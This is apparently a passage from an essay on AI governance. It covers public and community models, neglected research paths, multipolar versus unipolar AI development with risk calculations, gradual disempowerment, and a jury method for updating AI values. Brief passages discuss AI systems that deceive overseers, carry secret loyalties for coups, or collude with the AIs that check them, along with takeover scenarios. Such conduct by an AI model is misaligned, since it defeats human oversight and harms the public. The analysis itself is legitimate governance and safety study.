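Governments, universities and communities could also build their own AI. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model trained on a public supercomputer with text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, data and training code, so others can inspect or repeat every stage. BigScience had shown in 2022 that more than 1,000 volunteer researchers could build a model as large as GPT-3 with a French public supercomputer.

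Community AI projects can be small. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days in 2018 and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It controls the recordings and lets others use them only in ways that benefit Māori people. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has built datasets and translation systems for dozens of African languages, many of which large companies had served badly or not at all.

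Some public money is available. The European Union and its partners gave OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages, a budget of €37.4 million. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to a project led by the non-profit Ai2 to build open models for science. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model coordinated from Chile, started with about $550,000. Its developers could work with so little because they adapted an open-weight model from Meta.

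"Sovereign AI" has attracted more political interest than public AI, but it isn't the same thing. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). A country can become less dependent on foreign companies by giving contracts to a domestic one, but its citizens may gain no more influence over AI.

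Cost is a smaller obstacle for governments that cooperate. Developing a $500 million model would cost about $55 per person in Switzerland, but about $1.10 per person in the European Union. The harder problem is that the model would soon be out of date, so governments would have to keep paying. Voters might reasonably ask why they should fund a model that is worse than one they can download for free.

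Whether a public AI model is worth funding depends on its purpose. One that tries to match the best commercial chatbot will probably fail. One that provides reliable legal advice in a minority language, or lets scientists study exactly how training data affects behaviour, could be worth the money even if its scores on general benchmarks are mediocre. Public ownership doesn't guarantee that a model will serve the public, since a government could use it for surveillance or propaganda.

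### Ignored, outcompeted or absorbed

Few of these paths have been completely ignored. For several, the mainstream has adopted one part but not another, so the table splits them where necessary.

| Path | Best description in late 2026 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose tools instead of agents | Tried and outcompeted | Customers pay for systems that finish the work |
| Scientist AI | Ignored until recently | It has funding but no test at scale |
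| Teams of specialised agents | Absorbed | Companies already build and sell them |
| Safety of networks owned by many parties | Mostly ignored | No single developer is responsible for the network |
| Public consultation about AI | Partly absorbed | Companies have run small trials |
| Public authority over AI | Mostly ignored | Companies would have to give up control |
| Defensive technology | Partly absorbed | Security sells, but many public benefits don't |
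| Neuro-symbolic systems and world models | Absorbed | Large laboratories and investors support them |
| Neuromorphic chips | Tried and outcompeted for large models | They don't suit the leading methods |
| Whole brain emulation | Considered and judged too slow | Even a complete map may not be enough |
| Public models at the frontier | Tried and outcompeted | Companies spend far more |
| Community systems for small languages | Mostly ignored by large companies | The users are few or have little money |

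Companies tend to adopt the parts of an alternative that improve their products, and have less reason to adopt parts that would limit their control or mainly benefit people who don't pay them. Counting research papers would not reveal this, because "multi-agent systems" and "democratic AI" could both become popular topics while few researchers studied who is responsible for a network or who can veto a model's release.

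The case for more funding is strongest where a modest test could settle an important question. Scientist AI is the best example, since researchers could compare a small version with an ordinary model of the same size and see whether it predicts as well and deceives less. The case is weakest for whole brain emulation, because even a successful experiment on a fly would leave most of the uncertainty about humans unresolved.

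### AI systems that do research

AI could make all of these paths cheaper to explore, especially those that need a lot of thought and little computing. Suppose that testing a neglected method takes $2 million of researchers' time and $1 million of computing, while an experiment on a leading model takes the same amount of time and $50 million of computing. If AI cuts the cost of researchers' time by 90%, the total cost of the first project falls by 60%, from $3 million to $1.2 million, while that of the second falls by only about 3%, from $52 million to $50.2 million.

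Research agents could take over tedious work, such as labelling brain images, so a university with three specialists in an unpopular method could get much more done. This might help with the lack of critical mass that worries Kortum.

The companies with the best research agents have strong reasons to use them on the dominant paradigm. Anthropic's computing bill is nearly $10 billion a quarter, so an improvement that saved 1% would be worth almost $100 million every quarter. A 1% improvement to a method that nobody uses would be worth almost nothing at first. Research agents also need chips, and a company with few to spare will probably use them on the project with the quickest return.

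The agents might have their own bias, because they learn from a literature in which neural networks dominate. The models that Chen and colleagues tested also proposed a narrower range of ideas than people did. A funder could correct for this by telling the agents which methods to investigate. A full-size training run would still be expensive, however quickly the agents wrote the code.

*From AGI to ASI* lists paradigm shifts and recursive improvement, in which AI develops better AI, among its routes to superintelligence. The two could coincide if AI research agents discovered a better paradigm and companies adopted it. Today's methods would then no longer dominate, but control over AI might not spread more widely, because the companies with the most agents and chips would probably make the discovery first.

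Public funders could use the same agents to retest methods that researchers rejected in the past. At $100,000 per test, $50 million would pay for 500 attempts to repeat abandoned experiments with modern data and hardware. Most would presumably fail again. If the funder published every result, including the failures, anyone who thought a method was neglected could look up whether someone had tried it recently and what went wrong.

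## Whether many AI developers make lock-in less likely

Finding a better path for AI helps only if people can still switch to it. Critics of concentration argue that having many independent developers would keep switching possible and prevent any single set of values from becoming permanent. Writers on this subject call a world unipolar if one actor controls the most capable AI, and multipolar if several do. The possibilities range from one global authority, through a handful of state-run projects, to a network of thousands of independent people and AI agents.

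### The argument from plurality

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows for certain which values advanced AI should have, or which designs are safe.
2. People often discover errors by comparing a system with its rivals.
3. Independent centres of power can stop any one of them from taking permanent control.
4. A world with many developers therefore keeps correction possible.

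Uncertainty about values is hard to deny. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who launched the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 had succeeded at once, and that everybody then relied on a system with the researchers' values. People today would find those values repressive, and the system would have spent 70 years discouraging its users from changing their minds. Developers today have no obvious reason to think their own values will age better.

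Rivals can expose errors. Duettmann (2025), in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, points out that the public often finds faults in AI models that developers' own testers missed. Duettmann, who works at the Foresight Institute, expects a single dominant organisation to spend less on looking for faults than a whole industry would, which would make the organisation easier for an AI system to deceive. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes similar pressures on states, which a world government would not face. A badly governed country may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, import better technology or see reforms succeed elsewhere.

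Independent powers matter more if AI removes the other obstacles to permanent rule, because they could then be the last obstacle left. In the past, rulers died, their heirs had different ideas, soldiers disobeyed orders and new inventions destabilized governments. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions run by AGI could pursue the same goals indefinitely. William MacAskill of Forethought imagines Stalin with a digital copy of his own mind in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the army. MacAskill also suggests that a future dictator could design citizens to approve of him, and so might not need surveillance. He adds that few important inventions may eventually remain, so that new technology no longer threatens governments.

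They would have to act early, because a government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks that somebody could probably achieve it already.

Duettmann claims only that multipolar futures deserve more attention, and some of her reasons are better than others. An organisation with ultimate power would plausibly attract ruthless people, and MacAskill similarly expects future dictators to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average. Rival states might also attack first if they expected one project to take over the world. Duettmann's appeal to history is weaker. She associates unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide, but nobody has ever governed the whole world, and the totalitarian states of the 20th century all had rivals. Those rivals did help destroy Nazi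 Germany, which supports her argument, but only after a war that killed tens of millions of people.

### A model with five developers

A small calculation shows when extra developers make a disaster less likely. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of failing disastrously, such as by giving a very powerful system terrible values. With only one developer, the risk to the world would be 10%.

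If the world can recover as long as one developer succeeds, a disaster requires all five to fail. The chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, if they fail independently. But sometimes one failure is enough, as it might be if an AI system helped someone release a deadly virus. The risk is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Leading developers use similar methods and data, and their models share many mistakes, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that half the time a single cause determines the result for all five, and they either all fail or all succeed. The risks become

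all must fail: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 5%

one is enough: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.41 ≈ 25%

The table also includes the cases in between:

| Failures needed for a disaster | Independent developers | Shared cause half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 25% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

When all five developers must fail, similarity raises the risk about 5,000-fold and removes most of the protection. Adding more similar developers would not restore it. With 50, the chance that all fail would still be 5%, while the chance that at least one fails would rise to 55%. When one failure is enough, similarity reduces the risk, because the failures tend to happen together.

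A real developer could fail irreversibly or in a way that a successful rival could correct. Suppose the chances are 2% and 8%. The total risk is then 10% with one developer and about 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% with five independent ones. If the chances are instead 4% and 6%, the risk with five rises to about 18%. Five developers are therefore safer only if less than about a fifth of the possible failures are irreversible. If a shared cause determined all five outcomes half the time, the difference in risk between one developer and five would halve, but the same option would still be safer.

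A developer with bad values could be either kind of failure. If all five remain about equally powerful, the other four might be able to stop it from imposing those values on everyone. But one developer could pull far ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a project whose AI rapidly improved itself might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. If one developer takes control of everything, the world gets that developer's values, and the risk is about 10% however many developers entered the race. Forethought calls this scenario speculative but doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

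### Races that erode safety

The model assumes that a developer's chance of failure is the same however many competitors it has. Competition could raise that chance, because a company that spends six months on safety tests may lose its lead to one that spends six weeks. If each developer's risk doubled to 20%, the chance of at least one failure among five independent developers would be 67%. If a shared cause were responsible half the time, the chance that all five failed would be 10%, the same as the risk from one careful developer, so racing would have cancelled out the protection that remained despite the developers' similarity.

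However, two superpowers could race harder than a dozen companies that had agreed on common tests. Trying to create a monopoly could also make a race more dangerous. Forethought warns that countries left out of the leading project might steal its models, neglect safety or launch military strikes if they expected the project to become a world government. Forethought therefore recommends giving these countries major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

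Duettmann hopes that AI could help competitors cooperate. Personal AI assistants could look for mutually beneficial deals and negotiate the terms. If the assistants could read each other's code, each could check beforehand whether the other would keep the agreement. But a neural network consists mostly of billions of weights, and researchers can't yet reliably predict its behaviour by inspecting them. MacAskill discusses treaties that AGI systems would enforce in both countries, and he too says these would require a much better understanding of such systems. Until then, rivals would have to rely on ordinary inspections and trust.

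### Access to dangerous capabilities

Advanced AI might help people design biological weapons or attack computer networks. The risk of misuse depends mainly on how many people can use a powerful model without safeguards. If each of them has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk is 0.01% with 1,000 such people and about 9.5% with a million.

Five developers that guarded their models closely would add few people to this total, but one that published its model's weights might add millions. The objection is therefore much stronger against releasing the most dangerous models to everyone than against having several developers. Still, each additional developer is another target for thieves and another company that might design its safeguards badly.

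Duettmann points out that a monopoly would have its own security problem because it would be a single point of failure and an irresistible target. If a thief stole the world's only superintelligent system, nobody else would have a comparable system for defence.

Besides defensive technologies such as those in d/acc, Duettmann recommends giving outsiders earlier access to models, so that more people can look for faults, and paying rewards for flaws that AI discovers. She also suggests requiring the US National Security Agency to tell American companies about the security holes it has found in their products. These measures suit software because its owners may be able to repair it within days. They would do much less against a new virus, because making a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people takes far longer.

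### Bostrom's case for a single coordinating power

Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone.

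A singleton could solve problems that competing powers might never solve. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and stop one country from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's wealth. It could also resist harmful evolutionary pressures. If digital beings that did nothing but work and copy themselves began to outnumber all others, a singleton could change the rules that favoured them. In all these cases, a few reckless actors can harm everyone, so adding more independent powers increases the danger.

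Bostrom also gives the main argument on the other side. If one of many states goes bad, the others can survive and perhaps help, whereas if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does, and good enough surveillance might make its rule permanent. He suggests that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies within its borders, which would let people compare them. But the singleton could end that variety whenever it liked, so this protection would be least reliable if the singleton went bad.

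Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into nation states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence about the final step to a singleton, since every earlier society still had neighbours. But even a small yearly chance of a permanent singleton becomes large over time. At 1% a year, a multipolar world would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Having many developers might then delay lock-in without preventing it. A long delay would still be valuable if people used it to improve their values and institutions.

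### Competition that displaces people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies and governments even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. These institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't function without them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and each of these groups can refuse to cooperate. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, people would lose that influence.

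Governments with large oil revenues are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens than other governments do, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes them less responsive to those citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way, and it could also replace much of its army with machines.

Competition would drive the process. Suppose that 20 companies of equal size all have people in charge, until one hands its decisions to AI and starts to grow 10% a year faster than the others. It will have about 48% of the market after 30 years and 86% after 50, even if the other 19 keep people in charge. Countries would face similar pressure if automating their armies and ministries made them stronger. More AI developers could speed this up by competing to sell the cheapest replacement for human workers.

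It might seem that governments, markets and public opinion could correct each other. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- Institutions can also corrupt each other. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both politicians and public attitudes.
- A remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes.
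- Companies, states and individuals all have reasons to adopt AI at the same time.

The last reason resembles the shared cause in the five-developer model. Institutions that look like independent checks may fail together because the same incentive affects them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, protest and change their minds about technology. Their expectations could have large effects even before AI can replace them, just as a false rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore thinks a major social conflict is more plausible than a quiet decline.

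This is a fair criticism of any forecast of steady disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they worry that it will become less effective. A strike achieves little if the employer no longer needs the strikers. If both sides are right, people have the best chance of changing course while economies still depend on their labour.

A unipolar world would not avoid the problem. A world government could end the competition by banning companies from replacing people. But if its income came from AI and its soldiers were robots, it would need its citizens no more than competing states would need theirs, and its citizens would have to rely on its goodwill.

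Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring people's loss of influence, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions it makes. They also want to limit AI's influence and strengthen human control over institutions, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

### How a plural order could become permanent

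A world with many powers can also suffer value lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by whether powerful actors might still adopt values outside a narrow set, regardless of how many actors there are. If five countries each had an AGI to enforce their constitution, they could preserve five sets of values forever.

This arrangement would be most stable if defence were much easier than attack. Past periods of defensive advantage have always ended, because new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. But MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make such an advantage permanent, especially if people settle other star systems and can easily defend them. The first allocation of those systems could then last indefinitely. Letting settlers keep whatever they reached first would favour the most powerful groups of the time, and auctioning the systems would favour the richest.

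A strong defence protects countries from conquest, but it also protects bad governments from intervention. People could still emigrate or learn from examples abroad, unless their rulers closed the borders and controlled what they heard. Independent powers therefore protect best against lock-in when people, ideas and technology can move between them.

Rivals could also agree to make an arrangement permanent. MacAskill suggests that AGI-enforced treaties might benefit both sides by avoiding the losses of war. A lasting ban on biological weapons could be excellent, but an equally lasting agreement to divide the world between two powers and suppress all newcomers would combine some of the worst features of unipolar and multipolar worlds.

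Plurality might even disappear without one side defeating the others. Bostrom counts a world as a singleton if all its advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. That could happen with dozens of AI companies still in business, if they all trained their models to have similar opinions and people gradually adopted those opinions. Experiments have found that current models often give similar answers, but not that people's values are converging.

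### A few rival projects

The best number of developers may be more than one but still small. The next table extends the model to different numbers of independent developers, each with a 10% chance of failure:

| Developers | Risk if all must fail | Risk if one failure is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A second developer takes 9 percentage points off the chance that all fail. A third takes off only another 0.9 points and adds about 8 points to the chance that at least one fails. If two developers share a cause of failure half the time, the chance that both fail is 5.5%, so making the second project truly different from the first may be better than funding a third.

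To check each other, the projects would need to know what their rivals were building. One danger is an AI system with a secret loyalty, meaning that somebody has trained it to serve their interests while it appears to serve everyone's. *Here Are The Pathways* lists secret loyalties among the ways AI could help someone stage a coup, and recommends audits to detect them. A rival project's experts would have a strong incentive to find such a loyalty, though they might also use an audit to steal technology.

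A reader's comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives another reason to want different designs. An AI system that checks another's claims is less likely to collude with it if their designs are unrelated. The commenter also suggests that if two superintelligent systems came into conflict, people might be able to decide the outcome by siding with one of them. That idea is much less comforting, because people might not survive the conflict.

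Two or three projects could also collude or merge more easily than a dozen could. If one fell far behind, the world might quickly become unipolar. A plan for a few rivals would therefore need a way to keep them roughly equal, such as limits on how many chips each could use.

### A joint international project

Several countries could instead build AGI together. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* models its proposal on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. It holds that most of the benefit would come from giving one project a monopoly on AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

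Forethought has considered how such a project should work if it might turn into a world government. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It would also give each country a fixed share of the votes, because with one vote per citizen, a country could gain control by rapidly creating digital citizens. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought presents these as tentative implications of one scenario, not as an overall recommendation.

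The rules for changing the AI's constitution would be just as important. Suppose five members have 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the votes, and any change requires two-thirds. The largest member can't change the constitution alone, but it can block any change, because the others have only 60% between them. A high threshold makes both takeovers and the correction of mistakes more difficult.

The proposal would leave out most of the world's people. Forethought argues that expanding representation from one ruler to 100 million people is a far bigger gain than going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. These are reasons to avoid autocracy and to be cautious about global voting. But the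 number of people represented is a poor measure of how varied their values are, and the billions without a vote might not consider their exclusion a small loss.

The project's rules would expire after a fixed number of years, so that its members could write better ones with the help of AGI. Forethought's *Better Futures* essays also include explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. But an interim authority could use its first term to secure control of the second, as in MacAskill's account of lock-in escape velocity. An expiry date is more credible if members can withhold something the project needs. If one country made the chips, another made the chip-making machines and a third supplied the electricity, none could easily continue without the others.

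A joint project could keep some internal competition by funding two teams with different methods and letting each test the other's systems. It could also protect staff who publish their disagreements. These measures would help reduce the stagnation that Duettmann expects in large institutions, but the project's leaders could still abolish one of the teams.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies, under rules set by a government, and letting people around the world buy shares. This plan would spread the profits more widely and relies on familiar forms of ownership. Control would be harder to spread, because people with more money can buy more shares. Forethought also argues that company boards were not designed to govern political power and have never been tested in that role. A chief executive whose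 company had built AGI might ignore the shareholders.

### Values that people revise on a schedule

Freedman proposes a technical way to keep one AI system's values up to date:

1. Many people compare pairs of answers. Software finds a few dimensions that explain their preferences, and gives each person a weight on each dimension.
2. When somebody asks the AI system for a decision, it produces several different options. A jury of simulated people, based on the real people's weights, ranks the options, and a voting rule selects the winner.
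3. At regular intervals, a new group of people compares a smaller set of answers. The dimensions stay the same, so the developer has to calculate only the new people's weights, which costs far less than retraining the model.

Freedman tested this with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values varied on six dimensions: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose the typical weights for each century by hand. The software then estimated each person's weights from their comparisons of answers, and the estimates ranked pairs of new answers correctly 86–91% of the time.

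Juries of 30 then chose between answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, using four voting rules. Freedman drew 200 mixed juries, with equal numbers from all three centuries. On gender equality and marriage, the mixed juries most often chose the 16th-century juries' favourite under two of the rules, and the 20th-century juries' favourite under the other two. The 21st-century favourite was never the most frequent winner. Changing the voting rule could therefore change which century's favourite won, even if every vote stayed the same. Freedman acknowledges that the jurors, questions and voting rule chosen all affect whose values count.

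Freedman also calculates how far a jury can lag behind the population. If people's values shift by at most δ per period, and jurors serve for ω periods, the error from out-of-date jurors is at most

(ω − 1) × δ / 2.

Values here are directions in space, and exactly opposite values are 2 apart. If values shift by at most 0.02 a year and jurors serve for 11 years, the error is at most 0.1. Replacing the jurors every year would remove this error, but the jury would be smaller and might represent the population less well.

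The formula covers only the original dimensions. If developers in 1956 had left out animal suffering, later jurors who cared about it could not have expressed that concern, and the calculated error could still have been small. The developer would occasionally need to learn new dimensions, which is the resource-intensive step that the method tries to avoid.

A jury could also keep up with public opinion without improving it. If people had absorbed their values from AI advisers, an accurate jury would pass those values back to the AI, as in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled. If the public came to support persecuting a minority, the jury would support it too. Separate legal rights could protect people from some bad decisions, but somebody would have to decide which rights the jury couldn't override.

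A developer could also cancel the next revision or choose jurors who agreed with it. This would be easier to notice if rival developers recruited their own juries, because their systems would begin to give different answers. Users could then switch to a rival's system, unless the rivals had also stopped updating theirs.
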